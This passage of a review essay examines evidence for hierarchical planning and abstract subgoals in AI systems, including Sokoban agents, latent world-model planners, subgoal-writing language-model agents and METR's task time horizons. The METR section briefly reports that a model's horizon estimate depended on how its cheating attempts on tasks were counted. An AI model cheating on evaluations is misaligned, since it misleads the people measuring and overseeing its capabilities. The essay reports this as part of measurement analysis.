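Zawalski and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the distance estimates. Some solvers take long, structured routes and others take short, direct ones, so a network trained on a mixture of their solutions learns inconsistent estimates. A flat search relies on these estimates at every move, while a subgoal search uses them only once every several moves, after the true distance has changed by more than the error.

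In their calculation, each estimate may be off by up to 20 moves in either direction, and the search picks the best-looking of three candidates. If the candidates are single moves, each changes the true distance to the goal by at most 1. The error can be much larger than this difference, so the search gains on average only 0.025 moves of progress per move. If the candidates are subgoals up to eight moves nearer to or further from the goal, the gain is 0.175 per move, seven times as much. With perfect estimates, both searches would gain 0.5 per move. The calculation assumes that the system can reach every subgoal it proposes.

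Experimental results matched the calculation. As Zawalski and colleagues added more noise to the estimates, one flat search's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0%, while the better subgoal method's rate hardly changed.

Subgoals also helped when there were many possible actions. In one test, the researchers gave the Rubik's Cube solvers 100 identical copies of every move. The flat searches solved fewer than 35% of the cubes, because copies of the same move filled their lists of candidates. The subgoal methods were largely unaffected. This test is artificial, since a flat search that recognised duplicates would solve as many cubes as before. But subgoals also had a clear advantage in the inequality proofs, which naturally offer many similar actions.

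In Sokoban, between 14% and 22% of the positions that flat searches visited were dead ends, compared with 9% for the better subgoal method. Longer subgoals helped avoid dead ends but were harder to predict. With subgoals twice as long, one method still beat flat search on familiar types of board but failed on unfamiliar ones, because many of the positions it proposed were invalid or out of reach.

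In much of this evidence, subgoals make up for a poor heuristic, and a flat search with a good heuristic can do as well.

### A Sokoban agent with six levels

Pastukhov (2025), in *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks*, built a deeper hierarchy that learned without recorded solutions. Given a starting board and a target board, the top level proposes a board partway between them. The next level plans the first half in the same way, the program plays out those moves, and the level then plans the second half from wherever they led. This splitting continues down to the lowest level, which produces four moves at a time. With levels numbered from 0 to 5, level i produces a plan of up to

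4 · 2^i moves,

so the top level can plan 128 moves.

The agent solved 12.9% of unseen levels in a single attempt. It needs a complete target board, but the player's final position is unknown, so this attempt used a guess. When Pastukhov tried 36 possible final positions, the agent solved 46%. With search added, it solved 90.2%, using 36,000 calls to the hierarchy per puzzle.

Given the same 36 positions, level 3 solved 10.6% of puzzles by itself and level 4 solved 31.3%. Each extra level also doubled the maximum plan length, so this does not show that each one improved the planning. The top level's solutions averaged 103 moves, while level 4 can produce at most 64. On smaller boards, six levels did only slightly better than five. Pastukhov did not compare the agent with a flat planner given the same amount of computation.

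The experiment is more informative about the steps themselves. At the two lowest levels that propose boards, the proposals show the agent planning to move the boxes one by one. The agent also proposes each board before working out the moves, so its plans contain abstract steps. It learned these steps for itself, with Pastukhov deciding only how far apart they would be.

The agent's solutions were much longer than necessary. On a separate set of four-box levels, it solved 77% of the puzzles in an average of 100 moves, while the solutions from the program that generated the levels averaged 22.

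### Planning with a learned world model

A Sokoban program can simulate a plan exactly, but a robot has to predict the result. In a latent world model, an encoder turns a camera image into a long list of numbers, called a latent state, which is meant to keep the information needed for prediction. A predictor then takes a latent state and an action and produces the next latent state.

To plan, the system also encodes an image of the goal. It looks for the actions a₁ to a_h that make

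‖ F(a₁, …, a_h; z) − z_goal ‖

as small as possible. Here z is the current latent state, z_goal is that of the goal image, and F is the state the model predicts after all h actions. The bars stand for the distance between the two lists of numbers, which serves as the heuristic. A common way to find good actions is to try many random sequences, keep the best few, sample new ones close to those, and repeat.

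Over a long plan, prediction errors build up quickly. If every prediction adds an error of 1 and magnifies the existing error by 10%, the error after 16 predictions is (1.1^16 − 1) / 0.1, or about 36. A model that jumps straight to the same moment makes only one prediction, so it can be less accurate per prediction and still end with a smaller error.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* compared a fine-grained model with a coarse one on recordings of robot arms. To predict two seconds ahead, the fine-grained model needed up to 16 predictions and the coarse model needed one. The fine-grained model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the coarse model was more accurate beyond one and a half seconds.

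The paper's planner, HWM, uses both models. A third network compresses a sequence of primitive actions into a macro-action, which consists of a few numbers. The upper level searches for a series of macro-actions that ends near the goal, and uses the first state it predicts along the way as the subgoal. The lower level then searches for primitive actions that reach this subgoal. Both levels replan as new images arrive.

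The table shows how often HWM and a flat planner reached the goal.

| Task | Flat | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: move a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Robot arm: move a box | 0% | 60% |
| Robot arm: open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push a T-shaped block, goal 25 time steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Same, 50 time steps away | 55% | 78% |
| Same, 75 time steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Maze, goal 5–8 cells away | 100% | 100% |
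| Maze, goal 9–12 cells away | 84% | 95% |
| Maze, goal 13–16 cells away | 44% | 83% |

The robot tasks are hard for a flat planner because the arm must first do something that makes the scene look less like the goal. The gripper has to fetch a cup before moving it, but moving the empty gripper straight to the destination makes the image match the goal sooner, so the flat planner does that instead.

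To check whether the flat planner's world model caused its failures, the researchers gave it hand-made images of the arm grasping the object as subgoals. Its success rate rose from 0% to 80% for both the cup and the box. HWM also reached 80% with the same images. If only HWM had been given them, the comparison would have credited the hierarchy for gains that came from people choosing the subgoals. With subgoals it found itself, HWM reached 70% for the cup and 60% for the box.

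Extra planning computation does not explain these results. The published settings imply that the flat planner made about 216,000 one-step predictions per plan on the robot, while HWM made about 98,000. In a test on the pushing task, HWM reached a given success rate in as little as a third of the flat planner's planning time.

Model size doesn't explain HWM's higher success rates either. On the pushing task at 50 time steps, a flat model with 98 million parameters succeeded 35% of the time, while HWM succeeded 78% of the time with 94 million. However, the researchers did not give the two systems equal training. HWM's upper model for this task trained for 500 passes through its data, and the lower one for 100.

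Two of the figures are less certain than they look. The 50 trials for each object came from only ten arrangements, each repeated five times with very similar results. On the hardest mazes, the flat planner scores 44% in the main comparison but 63% in the comparison of model sizes. The higher score would cut HWM's lead from 39 points to 20.

The robot test also does not show that moving a cup requires planning with subgoals. π0.5-DROID, a model that turns images and written instructions into actions without this kind of search, succeeded with the cup 68% of the time and with the box 36%, though it had trained on far more data.

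HWM learned what its macro-actions contain, but its designers chose how long each one lasts. In the hardest mazes, its success rate ranged from 50% with macro-actions of 6 time steps to 78% with 12.

### Subgoals that only look good to the model

In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added the same kind of upper level to an existing flat planner, LeWorldModel, without changing its trained networks, and called the result Hi-LeWM. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block, the flat planner succeeded 94.0% of the time for goals 25 time steps away, 52.7% for 50 and 18.0% for 75. Hi-LeWM's success rates were lower, at 89.3%, 38.7% and 15.3%.

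The lower level was not the main problem. Given subgoals from recordings of successful attempts, the planner succeeded 73.3% of the time at 50 time steps. The researchers then compared the upper level's predictions with the recorded states at two successive points on the way to the goal. The prediction errors were 0.081 at the first point and 0.216 at the second with macro-actions from the recordings, and 0.347 and 0.011 with macro-actions chosen by the search.

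The search had found plans that seemed to end almost exactly at the goal but went through a poor first subgoal. Each macro-action in Hi-LeWM is a list of 32 numbers. The upper model was trained only on lists that came from real movements, but the search could try any list. The model's predictions can be badly wrong for lists unlike those in training, and a search for the best predicted outcome tends to find errors that make a plan look better than it is. The search scored only the end of the plan, so it did not penalise an unrealistic first step.

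Caselli and colleagues therefore restricted the search to macro-actions close to those from real movements. When the system planned once and then worked through its list of subgoals, success at 50 time steps rose to 64.0%, 11.3 percentage points above the flat planner. When it kept replanning, success at 75 time steps rose to 32.7%, 14.7 points above the flat planner.

These results are not a fair test of hierarchy against flat planning. At 50 time steps, the flat planner tried 9,000 action sequences per plan, while the hierarchical planner tried 27,000, plus 60,000 sequences of macro-actions. The researchers also reported the best of eight hierarchical set-ups but tried only about three flat ones. The evidence for restricting the search is much stronger because the settings and the amount of computation were the same with and without the restriction. Restricting the search raised success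 from 42.0% to 64.0% at 50 time steps and from 15.3% to 32.7% at 75.

The results also depend on the task. On a second task, moving a cube, the flat planner did about as well at 75 time steps (53.3%) as at 50 (52.0%). The unrestricted hierarchy reached 66.7% at 75, and the restriction raised this only slightly, to 69.3%. Caselli and colleagues put these results in an appendix because, they say, the task reveals less about failures over long distances.

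HWM may have avoided the problem partly because it had a similar safeguard, which limited its search to the range that covered most of the macro-actions in training. Its macro-actions for the robot also had only four numbers. With more numbers, the upper level still produced valid plans but more often chose subgoals that the lower level could not reach.

### Adding more levels

In HWM, both levels describe the world with the same latent states, so an upper level that plans a walking robot's route has to predict the position of every leg. In *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), each level learns its own latent states. Each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below and can drop details it cannot predict that far ahead.

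The system's upper levels dropped more detail in some tasks than in others. In a maze with a four-legged robot, researchers could recover the robot's location accurately from every level, but its leg positions became harder to recover at each higher level. A goal like "be at that corner", which doesn't specify leg positions, is the kind of abstract step that the fourth item on the checklist describes. In tasks that involved pushing or lifting objects, the upper levels kept nearly all the detail. Zhang and colleagues link this difference to speed, because the robot's legs move much faster than its location changes, while the parts of the other tasks all change at similar rates.

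They compared a flat planner with hierarchies of two, three and four levels. They limited planning computation and chose the settings on separate tasks.

| Task | Flat | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate four rooms | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| Lift a cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Push-T (push a T-shaped block) | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

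Three levels did best in three of the tasks, but on Push-T, adding a third level cut the success rate to less than half the flat planner's. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is a shortage of training data. Each training example must fit within one recording, and each added level roughly doubles the example's length, from 16 time steps for one level to 31, 61 and 121 for two, three and four. Push-T recordings average only about 125 steps, so the three-level system could use 58% as many examples as the flat one, and the four-level system only 14%.

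That cannot be the whole explanation, because on the cube task the four-level system had only 42% as many examples as the flat planner and still beat it by 23 points. But the cube task is so short that the planner skipped the third and fourth levels, so the rise from 47% to 60% cannot come from planning with a third level. It may come from training the levels together or from differences in the search settings.

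A further test separates the benefit of abstract steps from that of a better heuristic. Zhang and colleagues took the trained three-level system for the four-room task and planned with only its lowest level, one fine step at a time. This flat planner succeeded 43% of the time when they measured distance to the goal in the lowest level's latent states, and 71% of the time when they measured it in the top level's. The full hierarchy succeeded 96% of the time. About half of the improvement from 43% to 96% therefore came from a better estimate of distance.

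In the robot maze, planning with subgoals made a bigger difference. With three levels, flat planning with a more abstract distance measure reached at most 22%, while the full hierarchy reached 73%, partly because subgoals give the lower level a clearer direction. Along an expert's route, the measured distance to the final goal sometimes stops falling or rises, but the distance to the next subgoal falls more steadily.

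The benefit also depends on the training data. When the recordings showed the robot wandering at random, the two-level planner scored 11% and the flat planner 18%. With a mixture of wandering and purposeful walking, the two-level planner scored 54% and the flat planner 19%. A comparison on a single data set can therefore favour either planner, even when both train on the same data.

### Language-model agents with explicit subgoals

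Developers have also trained language models to write down subgoals. In an agent called HiPER, the model decides at every turn whether to keep its current subgoal or write a new one, and then chooses an action. For example, the subgoal "heat the object" should stay in place while the agent walks to the microwave, opens it, puts the object inside and turns it on.

Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues trained the hierarchical agent HiPER and two flat agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. All three used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. HiPER solved 83.3% of the tasks, and the flat agents solved 37.5% and 59.1%. But HiPER's subgoals lasted only 1.7 turns on average. On 55% of turns, HiPER replaced a subgoal it had set one turn earlier. On another 15%, it kept one that was at least eight turns old.

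HiPER's large lead over the flat agents is weak evidence for planning with steps that last several turns. In one training run, the agent almost stopped writing its decisions to keep or replace a subgoal in a readable form, yet it still solved 81% of the tasks. Writing a short note before acting may have helped, even if the note changed at the next turn. HiPER was also trained with a different algorithm, which gave separate feedback on subgoals and actions.

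The researchers' own method, STAC, keeps HiPER's design but discourages the agent from replacing subgoals too early or keeping them too long. During training, each decision to keep or replace a subgoal gets a score for how much better it turned out than expected. STAC subtracts 0.1 from this score if the agent replaces a subgoal after one turn or keeps one that has lasted eight turns or more. Replacements after one turn fell to 7% of turns, and subgoals lasted four turns on average.

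Success on ALFWorld rose from 83.3% to 91.4%, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 61.4% to 69.3%. With another small model, Llama-3.2-1B, success on ALFWorld rose from 28.6% to 52.1%. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the first ALFWorld improvement runs from 0.2 to 16 points. The largest gain, from 23% to 81%, was on tasks where the agent fetches and places two objects one after the other. These tasks require the agent to keep a subgoal until the first object is in place and then change it. But HiPER's results on these tasks varied widely between runs, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

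STAC's improvement over HiPER is better evidence for lasting subgoals than HiPER's lead over the flat agents, because STAC and HiPER differ only in two penalties, one for replacing subgoals too soon and one for keeping them too long. Most of the improvement seems to come from the first. The agent solved 89.2% of ALFWorld tasks with only the first penalty and 84.1% with only the second. But Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues chose the limits of two and eight turns themselves, and a stronger penalty of 0.4 lowered success to 87.5%.

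### What the failures share

Most of these failures occur where one level passes a step to another. Training or search scores the upper level by the final result, which is weak evidence of whether its steps are useful to the level below. An agent can collect all its reward with options or subgoals that last a single step. A search can find a plan that appears to end at the goal even if the lower level cannot reach the first subgoal. The lower levels of HWM and Hi-LeWM did well when given good subgoals from outside, so the systems lacked the ability to choose good subgoals themselves.

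People devised the remedies that worked. They kept the search close to real movements, limited the size of macro-actions, or penalised subgoals that were too brief or too persistent. The resulting steps were partly learned, since nobody specified which position HWM's arm should reach first or what STAC's agent should write. But the systems needed help with how long a step should last and which steps the lower level could carry out. A system that found its own abstract steps would have to learn both from experience.

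## Testing whether abstract steps arise without being built in

Hierarchical planners such as HWM have separate levels because researchers designed them that way. A more direct test is to train a network on primitive actions alone, then look inside it for units that stand for many actions. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google ran this test on two navigation tasks in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025).

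### What a network learns from predicting actions

In the simpler task, an agent moves one cell at a time on a 7-by-7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells. It must visit certain colours in a set order, and the attempt ends if it visits a wrong one. In the harder task, a simulated four-legged robot does the same on a 4-by-4 grid with four colours. Each of its primitive actions sets the forces at eight joints, and an attempt can last 500 actions.

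The researchers recorded expert agents at work and trained networks from scratch to predict an expert's next action, much as a language model predicts the next token. The recordings included what the experts saw and did, but no rewards and no labels for the colour an expert was heading to. The behaviour was still made up of unlabelled subgoals. On the grid, each subgoal was one of four fixed pairs of colours (0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7), and every training task was a sequence of three pairs. For the robot, each subgoal was a single colour.

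Identifying the expert's current subgoal helps a network predict the expert's actions. On the grid, simple probes identified the subgoal about 30% of the time from the network's early layers and 50% from its middle layers, compared with about 25% for guessing. Higher accuracy is hard to reach because the first steps towards one colour often lead towards another too. The probes' predictions became more certain as the expert got closer to the subgoal.

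To test whether the network could act on this information, the researchers kept its weights fixed and trained a matrix U for each subgoal. The matrix adjusts the network's activity e at one layer:

e ← e + U · e.

Applying these matrices in the right order steered the network through longer sequences than it had trained on, with a high success rate. The network had therefore learned routines such as "go to blue", which a simple adjustment could select. In this experiment, however, people supplied the subgoals and their order.

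### Finding the subgoals without labels

The researchers then added a second network, the metacontroller, which reads the first network's activity and produces the adjustments itself. At each time step t it proposes a code z̃ of eight numbers. A switching gate β, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the proposal to use:

z_t = β_t · z̃_t + (1 − β_t) · z_(t−1).

A gate value of 0 keeps the old code, and a value of 1 replaces it with the new one. Another component turns the code into a matrix U. If the gate stays at 0 for 20 steps, the same adjustment applies throughout, while the first network still chooses each action based on its current input.

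The metacontroller is trained to improve the frozen first network's predictions. Part of it receives the whole recording, including the future, because an expert's destination is often unclear until the expert arrives. The metacontroller could use this to pass on every action in advance, so training penalises codes that carry a lot of information. It can keep predictions accurate and the penalty low by sending a new code only when the expert changes subgoal.

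The training included no signal for when the gate should open, yet the gate became almost all-or-nothing and opened when the expert changed subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues call the match essentially perfect and illustrate it with three runs from each task. The match appeared over a range of penalty strengths, and they judged by hand whether the switches lined up. When they trained both networks together, the gate usually opened once at the start and never again, much like an option that takes over a whole task.

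The first network learned usable subgoals even from experts that sometimes moved at random. The metacontroller worked better with recordings that had fewer random moves, so the researchers gave it those.

### Reinforcement learning with abstract actions

The final test on the grid required six pairs in a row, twice as many as any training task, with a single reward at the end. The first network completed it by chance about once in a million attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because it had almost no successes to learn from.

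In a method called internal RL, a new policy network chooses the codes. Each code stays active until the gate opens, and then the policy chooses again. Reinforcement learning changes only this policy. If each code led reliably to one of the four pairs, six random choices would all be right once in 4^6, or 4,096, attempts on average.

Internal RL reached a high median success rate across 30 runs on both tasks. The robot's scores are relative to its experts, which completed only about 70% of the test tasks. None of the alternatives learned the tasks within a million attempts. One alternative used the same kind of codes but opened the gate at every step. It started with a fairly high success rate but didn't improve, which suggests that lasting codes matter most for working out which choices led to the reward.

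The trained network held information about the current subgoal and had routines for reaching it before the researchers added anything. They added the codes, the gate, the information penalty and the policy that chooses among the routines. Without these, the network repeated sequences like those in its training data and did not try subgoals in a new order.

This is good evidence that a network can learn abstract actions from primitive ones. "Go to blue" works from different positions and doesn't specify the route, as the fourth item on the checklist requires. Kobayashi and colleagues present the result as progress on how a system can learn to break a task into subgoals, a problem LeCun had left unsolved.

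But the experiment does not show planning with those subgoals. The policy learned from reward which code to choose next, and it could do that without predicting where any code would lead. Each task also had only one test sequence, so the policy could learn a fixed order of colours, even though the layout changed between attempts. To show planning, researchers would have to give the system a new order or goal and check whether it compares series of codes before acting.

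### Strategic phrases in written reasoning

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for a hierarchy in the reasoning that language models write when solving maths problems. They separated planning tokens, such as those in "let's try a different approach", from execution tokens, which carry out calculations and other routine steps.

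One method for finding planning phrases automatically takes phrases of three to five words from correct solutions and groups those with similar meanings. It keeps the 20% of groups that appear in the most solutions, on the theory that strategic language recurs across many problems. Every token in a phrase from these groups counts as a planning token, and all others count as execution tokens.

Wang and colleagues report two overlapping phases in reinforcement learning. Early on, models quickly become more confident in their execution tokens. Later, their planning phrases become more varied, while their answers get longer and more accurate. The researchers measure this variety by the entropy

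H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of all planning phrases that phrase i makes up. Four equally common phrases give an entropy of 2, and eight give 3.

The first phase was brief or absent in four of the eight models. Llama-3.1-8B-Base improved its routine steps but never began using more varied planning phrases, and its performance stalled and then declined. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that strategic exploration drives lasting improvement, but a model that stops improving for some other reason might also stop varying its phrases.

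*SCRIBE* (2026) found a similar order in models that use tools, without classifying phrases. The models first became more reliable at carrying out subgoals and later got better at selecting plans. But training rewarded the subgoal-level skills directly, so they did not arise by themselves.

### Extra credit for planning tokens

Wang and colleagues also built HICRA, a training method that gives planning tokens extra credit. HICRA modifies the standard method, GRPO, in which a model makes several attempts at a problem. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, which is the attempt's reward minus the average reward across the attempts. HICRA adds a fifth of that credit's absolute value to the credit for planning tokens.

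Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The average is 0.25, so tokens get a credit of 0.75 in correct attempts and −0.25 in wrong ones. HICRA changes these to 0.90 and −0.20 for planning tokens. Now take a phrase that appears once in every attempt and makes no difference to the answer. Its ordinary credits cancel out:

2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0.

With HICRA they add up to

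2 × 0.90 − 6 × 0.20 = 0.6.

HICRA therefore encourages strategic-sounding phrases even when they do not help. This makes it hard to treat their greater variety under HICRA as independent evidence of better planning.

HICRA improved results for some models. Averaged over six maths tests, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 48.7% with HICRA and 44.6% with GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only half a point, from 22.5% to 23.0%, and did worse on two of the six tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, HICRA's published scores on four tests are identical to those of another method, ORZ, which may be a copying error.

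*Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (2026), an outside test on geometry problems, found HICRA slightly better than supervised training. HICRA scored 24.3, well below the 31.7 of the study's own method, which assigns credit according to how much a hint changes the probability of each token.

### Whether a strategic phrase acts as a plan

The list of planning phrases includes "our strategy is" along with "but", "so", "now" and "okay". The last four are common in most reasoning, whether or not the writer has a plan. *STRIDE* (2026) shows that correct and wrong solutions share many of their most frequent tokens, so frequency alone does not identify the words that matter.

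The same word can also serve different purposes. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the answer as a model reasons and finds that this probability often jumps at one point. When the model writes "wait" before the jump, it is usually extending or reconsidering its reasoning. After the jump, it is usually checking an answer it has already reached.

Wang and colleagues removed a random 30% of their phrases and found that the entropy curves kept the same shape, so the result does not depend on a few phrases. This test does not show that the remaining phrases act as plans, because any large set of common phrases might give the same result.

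*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that reinforcement learning makes strategies more varied. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, one of the models Wang and colleagues used, and found that the model's reasoning became less varied, especially in the tokens that carry its logical structure. This result and Wang and colleagues' could both be true if a model uses more stock phrases in longer answers while relying on fewer kinds of argument. In that case, the variety of phrases would be a poor measure of the variety of plans.

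d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in more than a million pieces of written reasoning. Only about 6.3% contained one. Such changes did not become more common with training, and they usually went with lower accuracy. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' explanation of sudden "aha moments" as the discovery of new strategies. But the training was short, and the most closely studied model improved only from 31% to 35% on maths, so it may never have reached the second phase.

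There is better evidence that some written plans guide what follows. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to ten hard maths problems by a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the continuations where the model replaced the sentence with something different in meaning. They then compared the final answers in the two sets.

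Sentences in which the model stated a plan or reconsidered earlier work changed its answers more than sentences in which it calculated. When Bogdan and colleagues instead stopped the model and made it answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. They point out that an earlier plan may already have determined which calculations the model would do. The answer can then depend on a calculation even though the model chose its approach earlier.

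*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) supports this with a different intervention, in which a reasoning model briefly replaces a weaker one. Planning words were heavily over-represented among the tokens it supplied. On this evidence, planning sentences often affect the solution, but Wang and colleagues' list is too broad to identify them.

### Controls for claims of emergence

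Researchers can find apparent structure in a network that has learned nothing. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) trained transformers on sequences from a process with hidden states, then tried to recover those states from the networks' activity. When the states were easy to infer from the visible symbols, the method also recovered the pattern of transitions from an untrained transformer. When the states were moderately hard to infer, the trained networks did better than untrained ones in every run, so that result reflects learning.

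Kobayashi and colleagues did not include a frozen network with random weights in their comparisons. They did find that longer training usually made subgoals easier to control, which is partial evidence that the network learned them. A random network would be a useful control for their probes but too weak a control for the metacontroller, because a simple adjustment is unlikely to make a random network walk. A fairer comparison would be a network that had learned the same movements from recordings without recurring subgoals.

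For HICRA, the equivalent control would give extra credit to random tokens or to equally common phrases with no strategic meaning. Wang and colleagues tried neither control. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) includes a similar baseline for its own method, giving every token a random weight between 0 and 1.

**Subgoals that the training data did not mark.** Kobayashi and colleagues used no labels, but their experts repeatedly pursued the same few subgoals, so the network recovered units that were already in the data. Wang and colleagues say that language models inherit a hierarchy from human-written solutions, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) makes a similar claim in its title. Neither main study therefore passes this control. People also inherit most of their abstract actions, so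 a system that fails the control may still plan as they do, but whether it could invent a useful step remains unknown.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to passing this test. A model shortens strings of letters using a known set of rules, so researchers can check every step. One rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". After enough reinforcement learning, the model sometimes goes straight from "bae" to "a", a step not among the original rules. The hardest problems leave too little room to write out every single-rule step, which favours such shortcuts. However, the shortcut fixes all its details in advance, like a memorised chess opening, whereas an abstract step such as "go to the airport" leaves details to be worked out later.

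**Swapping one abstract action for another.** If a code means "go to blue", inserting it should send the robot to blue from anywhere. Kobayashi and colleagues collected codes from runs in which the robot reached a given colour and inserted them in other layouts. When they inserted a code at step 30, the robot reached the chosen colour 36% of the time, up from 23% without it. The study passes this control, but the effect is modest, and most attempts still failed. The codes came from noisy samples, which may partly explain why the effect was small.

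Bogdan and colleagues' experiment passes a version of this control for written sentences, because replacing a plan with a different sentence changed later answers. Hanna and Ameisen also swapped the features for one planned word with those for another. The models then changed an earlier word to match the new one in 20% to 52.2% of cases, generally more often in larger models. Wang and colleagues' study does not pass, because they did not replace one strategy with another.

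Kobayashi and colleagues' strongest result is the reuse of abstract steps in new combinations. The grid test visits the pairs in the order 0-1, 2-3, 4-5, 6-7, 0-1, 2-3, and none of these transitions between pairs occurs in the training tasks. The robot's test sequence also consists entirely of new transitions. In a separate test, inserting a code for a colour that had never followed the previous colour raised success from 10% to 24%.

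These tests recombine familiar subgoals on boards of the same size, so they do not show whether the routines would work in a larger or different environment. Wang and colleagues tested their models on new maths problems, but higher accuracy does not show that a model has reused a strategy. To show reuse, researchers would need to identify a strategy in one set of problems and check whether the same internal representation guides how the model solves another set.

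## Judging planning in agents that work for hours or days

Language-model agents now finish software projects that would take people days or even months. They cannot do this by searching over single tokens, because a search tree grows exponentially with its depth and the agents in one project described below wrote 690 million tokens. Either something divides the work into larger pieces, or the agent simply reacts to one situation after another. Success on long tasks is the strongest behavioural evidence for high-level planning, but what it shows depends on how much foresight the task required and who divided it up.

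### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and had AI agents attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

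METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result. The human time for a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts by skilled contractors. Each model tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

P(success) = σ( β · (log₂ h − log₂ t) ).

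Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ turns the result into a probability. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the model's chance of completing it is σ(−1.2), or 23%. The model's chance is 80% for a task of about 24 minutes.

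The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish much faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go that a person would build up in stages. The contractors start with little knowledge of the project, like new employees, so someone who knows the code well would need less time.

In the first half of 2026, models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure their time horizons well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more.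 METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In June, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if METR left those attempts out, and over 270 if cheating counted as success.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

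### Why a long task may need little foresight

METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Such debugging takes memory and persistence, but not necessarily much planning, since the agent can deal with each problem when it appears.

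Foresight matters most when mistakes are permanent, resources are scarce or other agents respond. METR's original tasks mostly lack these features. In a list that Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, METR acknowledged that none of the tasks involve other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. One bad push in Sokoban can make the level unsolvable, but in most programming tasks an agent can run the program, read the error message and try again. This lets it search by trial and error in the real environment without predicting anything.

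Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. Planning with abstract steps requires adapting to mistakes, but the horizon does not show at which level an agent adapts, whether by rewriting a faulty line after a failed test or by making the much larger revision of giving up on an approach.

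Length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each of six attempts at a task had an even chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Random slips that build up over a long task therefore cannot be the main cause of failure. Some tasks must contain a step that the model consistently cannot do, though the cause could as easily be missing knowledge as a missing plan.

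Agents do worse on ordinary work than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. These ratios are rough, because Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and derived the benchmark figures from a general capability score.

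OpenAI's reported success rates also vary by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that required code to run finished models. Monitoring can take a long time, but it mostly involves reacting to what happens.

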